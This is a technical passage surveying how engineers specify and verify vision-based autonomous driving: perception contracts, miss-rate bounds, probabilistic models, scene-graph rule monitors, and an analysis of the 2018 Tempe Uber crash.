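The second half rules out a car that stops much too early. With a limit of 800 seconds on an ordinary processor, about 56% of the starting states remained undecided. This was despite narrow test conditions, since the car always started 6 to 8 m away at 6 to 6.4 m/s and the proof covered only two seconds of driving. Using one image per state also limits the proof to one kind of weather, and Geng, Li and colleagues expect difficulties with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in light.

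Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, keep the variation but tie it to physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range, so a person can read which conditions a proof covers. They let these quantities change freely at every step, so the light can jump from bright to dim within a twentieth of a second. The proofs remain valid but are harder to complete than necessary.

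The table compares their results on the 10,000 cells of the braking benchmark with those of Cai and colleagues. A cell counts as "fails" if at least one starting state in it leads to a failure.

| Source of the images | Verifier | Proved | Fails | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey generator with random inputs | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| The same | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
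| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The many failures are weak evidence about the networks, because the simulated car can slow down by at most 7.9 m/s² and so hits the obstacle from about 32% of the starting states whatever the controller does. Nearly all the undecided cells in the last row are ones the researchers have not tried yet, and they estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

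Nobody had proofs like these for a camera-based braking system in 2020, but they still depend on small networks. For the colour images, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's attention-based perception network with a simpler one. In ten GPU-hours they could prove 120 cells with the simpler network but only 10 with an attention-based network of the original size, which estimated distances more than twice as accurately.

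The images measure 32 by 32 pixels. Shrinking the example camera's picture to a width of 32 pixels would make an adult 25 m away about one pixel tall and a third of a pixel wide. A stopped car is still visible at this resolution, but a pedestrian hardly is.

### From the simulator to the street

A proof over scenes applies to a real photograph only if g produces that exact photograph from some scene s, which practically never happens. To cover more real photographs, an engineer can require f to brake for every image within a pixel distance ε of g(s). But ε would have to be large. On images outside its training set, the colour world model of Akinwande and colleagues had a typical error of at least 15 grey levels per pixel, while robustness proofs for photographs usually use an ε of 8 or less.

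That error is also only part of the gap, because it compares the world model with CARLA. CARLA itself differs from a real street, and none of the measurements of these generators includes that difference. Geng and colleagues state that their certificates hold for the generated system and not the real one. As future work, they suggest a statistical bound on how far the two diverge. The result would then rest partly on proof and partly on testing, and the testing would require drives on real roads.

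Real recordings can also enter the model directly. Mitra and colleagues describe a project that starts from an idealised model of what the sensor would record and uses real data to learn how actual recordings differ from it. The researchers train a generator for ordinary disturbances such as blur, and a classifier that predicts which parts of the recording go wrong under severe ones, such as laser pulses that a shiny surface reflects away. The safety proof then depends on how accurate the learned disturbances are, which nobody has verified.

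More realism would not help with a scene that S leaves out. If no parameter of the simulator puts a person in a wheelchair, the proof covers no wheelchair users, and no counterexample or "unknown" result will reveal the omission. Girard-Satabin and colleagues list such coverage as a condition for their approach, next to realism. People can find this gap by reading the list of parameters, whereas they could not find it by reading the weights of a specification network. Reading the list becomes harder as simulators improve, since a realistic one may have thousands or even millions of parameters.

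The scene version of the braking rule also still depends on the word "pedestrian". In it, d and y are the coordinates of a figure that the simulator draws, and a pedestrian is whatever the simulator's designers modelled under that name. Girard-Satabin and colleagues accept this openly and ask whether a network avoids all pedestrians, given a simulator that defines pedestrians as certain patterns of pixels.

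If the simulator contains 40 body models, each in any of a million colours of clothing, the proof covers 40 million figures but only 40 shapes, and a man carrying a ladder may not resemble any of them. The designers have also decided, perhaps without noticing, which borderline cases count as pedestrians. If they classified a woman pushing a bicycle as a cyclist, then n is 0 when she is alone on the road, and the rule does not require the car to brake for her.

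## Bounds on perception error that make the car safe

In a simulator, the engineer knows the true distance to every pedestrian, but a proof covers only the images that the simulator can draw. A different approach leaves images out of the specification. The engineer states safety as a property of the physical system, such as "the car never reaches the pedestrian", and works out what this requires of perception, meaning the camera and the network together. When the true state of the world is s and perception reports s′, the two must satisfy a relation M(s, s′), for example that the reported distance is at most a few metres too long. A relation strong enough to prove the whole system safe is called a perception contract.

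Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, attributes part of the difficulty with images to how engineers divide the system. If the camera and the network are separate modules, the network's input is an image, so any requirement on the network has to refer to pixels. If they form one module, its input is the true position and its output is an estimate of that position. Nobody can say exactly which images show a lane line, but it is obvious what it means for an estimated position to be right. The same grouping works for the braking rule, because "the reported distance is at most 4 m too long" compares the reported distance with the true one.

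### Conformance and correctness

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a contract as a map that gives every true state s a set M(s) of permitted reports. It has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state s, and under every condition of light or weather considered, the actual report lies in M(s).
- Correctness: the system stays safe if perception returns any member of M(s) at every step, including the most harmful one.

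If both hold, the real system is safe. The argument looks circular, because M must cover every state the system reaches, and those states depend on perception. Li, Yang and colleagues avoid the circularity by starting from a crude overestimate of the reachable states.

Correctness concerns only the controller and the physics, so engineers can prove it with the established tools for control systems. Mitra and colleagues stress that network verifiers cannot check conformance, because the contract is not an input-output property of the network. It refers to the true distance, which an image file doesn't contain. When the engineer quantifies over scenes, the simulator supplies that distance. Here the engineer collects images with their true distances, from a simulator or from test drives with extra instruments, and counts how often the report falls inside M(s). Hsieh calls this a compromise that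 combines a proof that the contract keeps the system safe with a statistical estimate of how well the real perception fits the contract.

The bound still depends on what counts as a pedestrian, because the true distance d is the distance to the nearest person whom somebody labeled as one. If the test drives included no wheelchair users, a network that would miss all of them can still satisfy the bound throughout testing.

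### How wrong the distance may be

The controller from the first examples brakes when it receives a distance of 25 m or less. At 50 km/h the car needs 20.7 m to stop, on the assumptions about reaction time and brakes made there. Suppose perception reports d′ = d + e. The car then brakes once d + e ≤ 25, which means at a true distance of 25 − e, and it stops in time only if 25 − e is at least 20.7. So the report may be too long by at most 4.3 m:

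d′ ≤ d + 4.3.

Underestimating the distance makes the car brake early, so the safety rule doesn't limit underestimates. The companion rule does, because it requires the car to continue when the road is clear for 60 m, and an underestimate of 35 m would turn 60 m into 25 m, at which the car brakes. Both rules hold if d − 35 < d′ ≤ d + 4.3.

The permitted error depends on the car's speed, the road surface and the pedestrian's movement. At 40 km/h the car needs only 14.4 m to stop, so the reported distance may exceed the true distance by up to 10.6 m. At 50 km/h on a wet road, where the brakes might decelerate the car at only 4 m/s², it needs 31 m. That is 6 m more than the rule allows, so even perfect perception cannot make the rule safe. At 50 km/h on a dry road, a pedestrian walking towards the car at 5 km/h covers about 3.5 m while it stops, which leaves a margin of only 0.8 m.

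A contract that doesn't mention the image can still expose an error in how perception interprets it. Suppose perception estimates distance from apparent height, using a fixed height of 1.8 m for everyone. For a person of height h at distance d, the reported distance is then d′ = 1.8·d/h. The contract requires this report to have fallen to 25 m by the time the person is 20.7 m away, which happens only for people at least 1.49 m tall. For a child 0.9 m tall, the reported distance is twice the true distance, so the car starts to react when she is 12.5 m away and hits her at about 39 km/h. Labelled data reveal this failure only if they include children.

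### A missed person is not a distance error

A network that overlooks a pedestrian reports no distance rather than a wrong one. If the engineer leaves misses out of the error measurement, a network that finds half of all pedestrians and locates those exactly has an error of zero. If the engineer counts a miss as an infinite distance, a single missed image breaks the contract, even if the car still had time to brake. The contract needs a separate term that limits how many misses can occur in a row.

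Assume that the camera takes ten images per second, the pedestrian stands still, the reported distances are exact, and the controller keeps braking once it has started. The car moves 1.39 m between images, so if one image is taken just over 25 m from the pedestrian, the next is taken at about 23.6 m. This is the worst case for the first image within 25 m, and each missed detection lets the car travel another 1.39 m before it starts braking.

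| Images missed in a row | Distance at the first detection, worst case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.6 m | Stops with 2.9 m to spare |
| 1 | 22.2 m | Stops with 1.5 m to spare |
| 2 | 20.8 m | Stops with 0.1 m to spare |
| 3 | 19.4 m | Hits the pedestrian at about 15 km/h |

The car can always tolerate two missed images. It can tolerate three only if the first is taken very close to the 25 m mark, which happens less than one time in ten. The second term of the contract therefore requires that at least one of any three consecutive images taken within 25 m leads to a report of the pedestrian.

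Missed detections and overestimated distances use up the same margin, so each distance to spare in the table is also the largest overestimate that the car can tolerate with that number of misses. With no misses, the limit is 2.9 m, because 4.3 m would apply only if the camera measured continuously. For the pedestrian walking towards the car, the remaining 0.8 m is less than the distance that closes between two images. Even perfect perception at this frame rate therefore does not guarantee a stop, and the rule needs a threshold above 25 m.

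*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) analyses a similar case, in which a car travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car. A lidar-based detector sends ten results per second to a tracker, a program that remembers objects and drops one only after nine consecutive misses. Physical analysis and simulations showed that the shortest interruption of braking that can cause a crash lasts 0.48 s, or five results, so a crash takes at least 9 + 5 = 14 misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same two numbers for a camera-based detector and counts a miss as hazardous only inside a marked region ahead of the car. A tracker would not help with a pedestrian who has just stepped out from behind a van, because it can only remember people the detector has already found.

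Salay and colleagues then turned the limit into a probability. On recorded city driving, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary scenes and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. To allow for the small samples, they used upper limits of 6.7% and 11% for the miss rates. An approach includes at most 55 detector results. If misses are independent, 14 or more occur in about 1 in 87,000 ordinary approaches and 1 in 485 crowded ones, or roughly 1 in 10,000 overall when weighted by how often crowds occur. They assume one approach every 500 m, or 80 per hour at 40 km/h, which gives a bound of one crash in about 125 hours of driving. The bound is deliberately pessimistic because they count any 14 misses in an approach as a crash, even when the tracker would have bridged them.

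The assumption of independence is optimistic, however, and it matters much more. Whatever makes a detector miss a car in one frame, such as an unusual surface, is still there in the next. Salay and colleagues acknowledge this for errors caused by reflective paint, but their calculation leaves it out. In the extreme case, where the detector either sees a given car throughout or never sees it, up to 6.7% of ordinary approaches would end in a crash, nearly 6,000 times the calculated share. The pedestrian contract has the same weakness. With a miss rate of 5%, three independent misses in a row have a probability of 1 in 8,000, but if the misses all come from pedestrians the network never detects, such as a woman in a dark coat, the probability is 1 in 20. To check the contract, the engineer has to count whole approaches instead of images. If 300 independent approaches contain no run of three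 misses, the true share of approaches with such a run is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

### Safe light and sun angles for a landing

One fixed error bound rarely fits all conditions, because a network that works well at noon may fail at dusk. If M has to cover both, it becomes so loose that the correctness proof fails. Li, Yang and colleagues therefore use a program to search for the conditions under which a contract exists. Their aircraft lands using a camera, starting 2.3 km from the touchdown point. A network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and heading. To be safe, the aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway.

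The program starts with a wide range of conditions, with ambient light levels from 0.2 to 1.2, where 1.0 is normal, and a range of sun angles. It samples states and conditions in a simulator and records the reports. It then fits M(s), whose centre and radius vary with the state, so that the desired share of reports falls inside. Next, it computes every position the aircraft could reach if perception returned anything in M(s). If any of these positions lie outside the boxes, the program splits the starting region, drops the conditions under which the reports are furthest from the truth, and starts again.

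After twelve rounds, the program had a set of conditions with a proof of correctness. The set has an irregular shape that a person would be unlikely to write down. It mostly excludes very dim and very bright light, and it also excludes a region of almost normal light in which the sun's glare washes out the runway markings. It includes a region of dim light because the sun's angle there compensates for the dimness. In ten simulated landings under excluded conditions, the aircraft left the boxes eight times. For a second starting region, the program reported a counterexample instead of a proof, and all 30 simulated landings from that region failed.

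This method lets engineers find an operational design domain instead of guessing it. For the braking rule, the program could start with every light level from noon to an unlit street and remove levels until the contract on distances and misses holds. It can vary only the conditions that someone has listed, which in this study were two numbers.

Li, Yang and colleagues wanted at least 90% of reports to fall inside the contract, with 99.9% confidence and a sampling error of one percentage point. By a standard inequality this takes about 34,500 samples, and they used 40,000. The final contract contained 92.4% of them. The inequality strictly requires samples that were not used to fit the contract, but conformance was also high on fresh data, with 98.6% of about 30,000 reports from 30 simulated landings falling inside.

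The theorem, however, requires 100%. At 98.6%, about 14 of the 1,000 reports in each landing violate the contract, so the proof does not strictly apply to a typical landing. All 30 landings were still safe, and only one left the region the program had computed. Brief violations probably do little harm to an aircraft that corrects its course continuously, but this conclusion rests on 30 simulations, and the proof does not cover such violations. In a second study, a racing drone flew through gates under a contract that contained only 72.4% of the reports. It stayed safe in all 20 runs inside the computed conditions and failed in 19 of 20 outside them.

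### Deriving the requirement from the controller

The bound d′ ≤ d + 4.3 is stricter than necessary. When the pedestrian is 60 m away, a report of 200 m does no harm. With continuous measurement, the car stops in time if the report has fallen to 25 m by the time the true distance is 20.7 m, whatever the earlier reports were. A condition that excludes only unsafe behaviour is called the weakest assumption.

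Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, derive such conditions automatically, without running the network. In their example, an aircraft follows the centre line of a taxiway, and a 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. They divide both quantities into ranges, which turns the controller and the aircraft's motion into a system with finitely many states. They first check that the system is safe with perfect perception, since otherwise no requirement on the network could help. Then they allow the network's estimates to take any value, mark every sequence that ends in an unsafe state, and work backwards to the last estimate that could have prevented it. The sequences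 that remain define the weakest assumption about the network that keeps the aircraft safe.

With three ranges for each quantity, there are nine possible reports. Suppose the aircraft is far to the right of the line and pointing further right. The controller has to turn left, and three of the nine reports make it do so:

- right of the line, pointing right (the truth)
- right of the line, pointing straight ahead
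- near the line, pointing right

The network may therefore be wrong about the position or the heading, but the other six reports lead to an unsafe state. An engineer can test the network against this requirement, which is easier to meet than exact accuracy and more relevant to safety. The industrial partner uses these conditions to help set its requirements for the network.

The computation is fast because it leaves out the network and the camera. For 303 possible reports, it took 82 seconds on a laptop and produced an assumption with 301 states, compared with 92,709 for the model of the controller and the aircraft.

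Păsăreanu and colleagues also derived a version that refers only to the network's reports, so that a monitor can check it during taxiing without knowing the true position. This version has to be stricter. Using TaxiNet's error rates on 11,108 images, they calculated how likely the network is to violate it. The probability approaches 1 as the aircraft taxis for longer, for both versions of the network they tried. The monitor keeps the aircraft safe, but it is almost certain to interrupt a long enough journey.

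### From error rates to the probability of a crash

A contract that must always hold suits perception badly, because every network makes some errors. Engineers can instead accept errors at a known rate and calculate how often they lead to a crash. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) does this for a car driving towards a fixed place on the pavement that contains a pedestrian, some other object, or nothing. The car must stop just before that place if a pedestrian is there, and must not stop there otherwise. It must never stop earlier.

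The analysis starts from a confusion matrix, a table showing what share of the images in each true class the network assigns to each label. At every time step, the model draws a label with these probabilities, and the controller treats the label as correct. The result is a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Existing programs can calculate exactly how likely such a chain is to obey the three rules.

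Suppose the network recognises a pedestrian in 95% of images and the car has three time steps to slow down. If the car has to brake in all three, its probability of stopping is 0.95³, or about 86%. If two are enough, the probability rises to 99.3%. The network is equally accurate in both cases, so the difference comes from the brakes. Badithela and colleagues also found that the network that misses the fewest pedestrians does not always best satisfy the specification, because two of the rules forbid needless stops.

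The chain draws a new label at every step, which again treats errors as independent. If the network instead recognises the pedestrian either at every step or at none, both cars have a 95% probability of stopping. Assuming independence therefore makes one car look safer than it is and the other more dangerous.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, criticise two other simplifications. The first is to treat measured error rates as exact. If a network misses 5 pedestrians in 100 images, the true rate could plausibly be between 1.6% and 11.3%. At 11.3%, three independent misses in a row are more than eleven times as likely as at the measured 5%. The second is to use one rate for a whole range of distances. If the network misses 2% of pedestrians at 20 m and 10% at 30 m, a single rate of 6% understates the risk at 30 m, where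 the car should begin to brake.

Their model therefore gives every error rate as an interval. Confidence intervals account for the limited data, and a fitted curve describes how the rate changes with distance inside each distance range. The verifier then uses the worst rate in each interval. They prove that, with high probability, the calculated chance of safety is no higher than the true one. They tested this on automatic emergency braking, once with an artificial detector of known quality and once with the recent YOLO11 detector in CARLA. In the experiments, their estimates did not overstate the chance of safety, but those of simpler models did.

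Error rates also depend on conditions. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, report that TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. An equal mix of the two would give about 73%, which is inaccurate for both conditions. Watson and colleagues build a separate Markov chain for each condition and call a stretch of driving under one condition a scenario. For each scenario, they compute the probability of failure from every starting state and the states in which the surviving runs end. These results can be combined across consecutive scenarios. If 1% of runs fail in a bright stretch and 4% of the rest fail in the dark stretch that follows, about 5% fail in total (1% + 0.99 × 4%).

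No one can know in advance how many tunnels a car will meet, so Watson and colleagues also give rules that bound the probability of failure for scenarios in any order. They applied the method to the taxiing aircraft and to a simulated model racing car with lidar, for which the scenarios were straights, left turns and right turns. An expert has to list the conditions and supply data for each. Streets lit by lamps would need their own scenario.

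All these models describe the environment their data came from. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, add a step for a new environment. They use data from the original environment to build a model with intervals for the error rates, and prove that for any system within those intervals, a run is safe with probability at least 1 − β. Then they collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that the error rates there lie within the intervals. So with probability 1 − γ, a run in the new environment is safe with probability at least 1 − β.

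For instance, suppose a proof covers every miss rate up to 7%, and a carmaker records 100 independent images of pedestrians in a new city. If the carmaker considered all miss rates equally likely beforehand and the network misses 4 of the pedestrians, the probability that the true rate is within the proven range is about 84%. If the network misses 10, the probability is about 10%. The proof is still valid, but there is little reason to think it applies to this city.

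Peper and colleagues tested the method on an artificial navigation task and on a standard toy problem in which a car has to swing back and forth to climb out of a valley while a network estimates the car's position from pictures. The second step reliably separated familiar environments from changed ones. Both test settings are less varied than a street.

### The assumptions that carry a proof to the road

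*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collects 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers, published between 2014 and 2024, on controlling, verifying and monitoring physical systems. In this paper's account, a proof establishes something about a model, and an assumption is a testable statement that links the model to the real system. If the assumptions hold, the guarantee carries over to the real system, and otherwise it is established only for the model.

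Safety was the most common guarantee, though it often held only for particular starting states. Papers frequently underspecified their assumptions about sensing and perception, and rarely stated their assumptions about neural networks explicitly. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin ask researchers to describe and test these assumptions. A list of assumptions for the 25 m rule could use five of their categories.

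| Category | Assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical dynamics | The brakes reach 7 m/s² | Rain or worn tyres |
| Environment and agents | The pedestrian stands still | She walks towards the car |
| Starting state | The car drives at no more than 50 km/h | A driver who exceeds the limit |
| Timing | An image arrives every 0.1 s | An overloaded computer that skips images |
| Perception | Never three misses in a row, and distance errors within the margin | A dark coat on an unlit street |

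The car can check its speed and its clock continuously, but it cannot check the assumption about perception this way, because that would require the true distance, which it uses the camera to estimate.

### Acting on the worst state that fits the report

Because the controller doesn't know the true state, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use the contract to infer every true state that could have produced a given report. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous of these states were the true one. Under the contract d′ ≤ d + 4.3, a report of 27 m means that the pedestrian is at least 22.7 m away, so the controller acts on 22.7 m and brakes, whereas it would have continued if it had acted on 27 m.

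They tested this in CARLA on a car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane, using one network to find the vehicle and another to find the lane. Three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but with the networks it was safe only in the nine with clear weather. In the other 45 it collided or left its lane. The correction made 33 of these 45 (73%) safe. The corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception, so the car did not become safe by driving very slowly.

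Miao and colleagues prove that the correction always works if perception conforms to the contract. They learned the backward contract from about 5,000 pairs of true states and reports, collected in three hours of simulated driving. On new data it contained the true state 91.2% of the time, but the theorem, like the one for the landing aircraft, assumes 100%. Perception violated the contract in all 12 remaining failures.

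A missed pedestrian is harder to correct for than a wrong distance. If the contract allows two misses in a row, a person could be 5 m in front of the car when the vision system reports "nobody ahead". A controller that acted on the most dangerous possibility consistent with each report would therefore brake on every empty road. To avoid this, it would have to consider the last three reports together. If the contract holds, three reports in a row without a pedestrian mean that nobody was within range for all three, but someone could still have stepped out a tenth of a second ago.

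## Rules over detected objects

A perception system that lists objects, each with a class and a position, gives an engineer terms that pixels lack. The engineer can then translate "if a pedestrian is on the road, brake" almost word for word into a formula, and a program called a run-time monitor can check it while the car drives. Unlike a verifier, the monitor checks only the current drive.

### One moment as a graph

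Many recent monitors store the object list as a scene graph, which represents objects and the relations between them. Suppose the car is in lane 2 and a woman stands 22 m ahead in the same lane. The graph has nodes for the car (called "ego" in this literature), the woman and lane 2. Edges labeled "is in" connect both the car and the woman to lane 2, and another edge records the 22 m between them.

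First-order logic, which can express "there exists" and "for all" over objects, describes one such graph:

Danger = ∃p (Pedestrian(p) ∧ SameLane(p, ego) ∧ Distance(p, ego) ≤ 25)

Here ∃p means "there is an object p in the graph such that", and ∧ means "and". A monitor evaluates the condition by following the car's "is in" edge to lane 2, collecting everything else in that lane, and checking whether any of it is a pedestrian within 25 m. *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs* (Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues, 2023) presents a small language for such queries.

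### The braking rule over time

Temporal logic describes sequences of frames. G means "at every frame", X means "at the next frame", and "a U b" means that a holds until b does. With → for "implies" and ∨ for "or", the pedestrian rule becomes:

G (Danger → (brake ∨ X brake ∨ XX brake ∨ … ∨ XXXXX brake))

Whenever a pedestrian is in the car's lane and within 25 m, the car must start braking in that frame or one of the next five. At ten frames per second, five frames last 0.5 s, the reaction time used in the earlier calculations.

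A car that brakes for one frame and then drives on satisfies this formula. The engineer can replace each "brake" with "brake U (stopped ∨ ¬Danger)", where ¬ means "not", so that braking continues until the car has stopped or the danger is over. But if the detector misses the woman in one frame out of every six, ¬Danger becomes true before the five frames run out, and the car never has to brake. A safer version ends the requirement to brake only after the detector has missed her for several consecutive frames.

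Each part of the formula now rests on something that the car measures or estimates.

| Part of the rule | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| ∃p | The detector has found her, and the tracker has kept her |
| Pedestrian(p) | The class that the software gave her |
| SameLane(p, ego) | Her estimated position and the detected or mapped edges of the lane |
| Distance(p, ego) ≤ 25 | The estimated distance |
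| G and X | Images that arrive on time |
| brake and stopped | The car's own commands and speed, which it can read directly |

If a monitor reports no violation during a drive, the object lists o₁, …, oₙ and the car's commands u₁, …, uₙ satisfy the formula. But the original sentence is about the true scenes s₁, …, sₙ. Satisfying the formula implies that the car followed the rule on the street only if perception reported every real danger in time, and a perception contract has to guarantee this.

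### Traffic law as formulas

Toledo and colleagues formalized nine rules based on Virginia's driving code. They monitored three leading research driving systems in CARLA, on ten routes each. Because several rules had more than one threshold, there were 15 monitors, which reported 188 violations out of a possible 450.

Some of the violations reflect problems with the rules more than with the driving. One rule forbids stopping when nothing is within 7 m ahead and no red light or stop sign applies. The systems broke it on 17 routes, but on four of these the car was waiting behind a vehicle slightly more than 7 m ahead, and on another four a traffic light was just changing from red. Like property 2 of ACAS Xu, the rule was stricter than its purpose required.

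The language also could not refer to the same object in two different frames. The monitor therefore could not distinguish a car that stays too close to a van from one that is too close to the van, changes lanes and is then too close to another car. *Scene Flow Specifications* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) solves this with symbolic entities, which are names that stay attached to one object over time. Its language, SceneFlow, can express "the car that arrived second waits until the car that arrived first has left". The monitor runs a separate copy of the check for each relevant assignment of names to objects.

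Of the 207 sections in the code's chapter on traffic, 114 apply to automated cars. The older language could fully express 87 of these, and SceneFlow can fully express 110. The section on stopping for pedestrians is one of eight that the older language covered only in part. The four that SceneFlow cannot fully express are too vague for any logic, such as the ban on driving "in a manner so as to endanger" life or property.

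In 30 simulated drives by three systems, the monitors detected 34 failures to yield to a car that had reached an intersection first. The counts for following distance and for overtaking bicycles are less meaningful because no system broke those rules at reasonable thresholds. The researchers tightened the thresholds until violations appeared.

Checking takes longer as the number of objects grows. *Scene Flow Specifications* reports that parallel checks of the car's own behaviour finished within 0.21 s for 95% of frames, but the slowest took 13.46 s. The target was 0.5 s because the graphs arrived twice per second. Two graphs per second is too few for the pedestrian rule. At 50 km/h the car travels 6.9 m between graphs, so the monitor may first register a pedestrian 18.1 m away, when the car needs 20.7 m to stop.

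Both studies built their graphs from the simulator's own data, so the object lists were correct. This is a good way to test driving decisions, but it does not show how well the monitors work with object lists built from real camera images.

### Requirements on the object list itself

Engineers can also write rules about the list of detected objects. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* introduces Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic for this purpose. It combines temporal operators with operations on regions of space, such as the overlap between two boxes. One requirement is that the system assigns a class to every new object within one second and keeps that class until the object disappears. Others are that every three-dimensional box contains at least one lidar point, and that objects do not jump from place to place between frames.

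A program can check such requirements without the ground truth, because it only compares the list with itself or with the raw sensor data. In one recording from KITTI, a public driving data set, a detector labelled a road user "cyclist" in the first two frames and "pedestrian" in the third, 0.08 s after the first. At least one label must be wrong, even if nobody knows the correct class. The same checks found inconsistent labels in public data sets. If "never change class" is too strict, the engineer can require the right class in at least four of every five frames, though checking this requires the ground truth.

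A detector can be consistent and still be wrong. One that labels every wheelchair user "vehicle" throughout keeps each object's class constant, and one that reports no objects satisfies all three requirements. The paper's monitor also checks recordings after the drive, so it can reveal a poor detector but cannot make the car brake.

### Drawn rules and generated tests

Temporal formulas are hard to read for people who don't work with logic, and a mistake in one may go unnoticed. *Abstract Scene Graphs* (Saxena, Westphal and Fränzle, 2025) therefore lets engineers draw the rule as a graph with conditions attached. In the paper's example, the car starts to brake once it is at most 20 m from a static obstacle. The drawing shows the car, the obstacle and the lane, with "velocity = 0" on the obstacle and the distance limit on a dashed line.

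To check a scene, the program first searches the scene graph for a part with the same kinds of objects and relations as the drawing, then tests the numbers. This search can become very slow for large graphs, and the paper, a research preview, gives no running times. The program also assumes that at most one part of the scene matches. If one pedestrian is 40 m ahead and another is 15 m ahead, it could pick the farther one, find the distance too large and conclude that the condition does not hold. A usable version has to try every match.

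A formal rule can also be used to generate its own tests. Random traffic rarely creates the situation that a rule describes, and a drive with no pedestrian does not test the braking rule. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) generates simulations from the rule's precondition. It splits every "or" into separate cases. If the precondition is "a pedestrian or a cyclist is in the lane", the cases are a pedestrian alone, a cyclist alone, and both. For each case, it builds a starting scene and chooses paths that steer the vehicles towards the required situation.

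Saha and colleagues used eight SceneFlow rules, a relaxed version of one of them, and two driving systems. With 80 simulations per system, they covered 12 of the 15 feasible cases. The best alternative, which filled the roads with ten times as many randomly placed vehicles, covered 5. Neither method produced two cars reaching an intersection in the same frame, which at 20 frames per second means within 0.05 s. Neither produced an overtaking manoeuvre in the opposing lane, because the driving systems never attempted one.

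These figures measure how many situations the tests created, not how well the systems behaved in them. All the simulations were set in one virtual town at noon in clear weather, and none of the rules concerned pedestrians.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a lamp-lit road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system first detected her 5.6 s before impact, when the car was about 110 m away and travelling at 72 km/h. Under the assumptions used earlier, a car at that speed needs 39 m to stop. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists how the software classified her.

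| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between staying still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
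| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays where it is, partly in the car's path |

The system "never classified her as a pedestrian", according to the investigation, as quoted by Streetsblog (2019). A rule that begins "if a pedestrian" would therefore never have applied, and a monitor using the car's own object list would have reported full compliance until impact.

Adding cyclists to the rule would have helped little. The software labelled her a bicycle 2.6 and 2.5 s before the impact, but at those times it did not predict that she would enter the car's path. When it first placed her partly in that path, at 1.5 s, it had gone back to labelling her an "unknown object". A rule for any object in the path would have applied at that point, about 28 m before the impact. That was too late to stop, but on the same assumptions braking would have cut the impact speed from 63 to about 40 km/h.

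To brake earlier, the car had to predict that she would keep walking. The software normally predicted an object's path from its previous positions, but it discarded them every time the object's class changed, so the changing labels also affected the predicted path. It assigned no destination to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it could extrapolate the movement of someone it kept classifying as a pedestrian.

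A check that objects keep their class would have detected the problem by 2.7 s before impact, when the car was about 50 m away. If the car had slowed down in response, it could have stopped in time. However, the KITTI example shows that labels also change in ordinary traffic, so a car that braked at every change would often brake needlessly.

The perception failure was only one cause of the death. The NTSB also found that the operator was looking away from the road, that Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, and that Uber's system was designed not to brake in an emergency when a collision was no longer avoidable. Uber changed the software after the crash and told the NTSB that the new version would have begun braking more than 4 s before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

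### Driving models without an object list

Some newer driving systems use one trained network to turn camera images directly into a path or into steering and braking commands. These end-to-end models may never produce a list of detected objects for a monitor to check. REDriver, a tool that corrects rule violations while a car drives, only works with systems whose perception, planning and control modules it can access.

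One solution is to give the monitor its own perception system. *Correcting Autonomous Vehicle Behavior to Ensure Rule Compliance*, by Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues, presents M4PC, a monitor that treats the driving system as a black box. M4PC feeds the same camera images to a separate network, UniAD, and builds a scene graph from the result. If the driving system's command breaks a rule, M4PC changes it to the nearest permitted value. When something is within 10 m ahead in the same lane, the command must lie between −1 (full braking) and −0.25, so M4PC replaces full throttle with −0.25.

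This rule covers any object, so it would still apply if an object's detected class changed. But even with full braking and a reaction time of 0.5 s, a car can stop within 10 m only from speeds up to about 32 km/h. M4PC guarantees that the corrected command obeys every rule that applies to its own graph, but not that the car stops in time.

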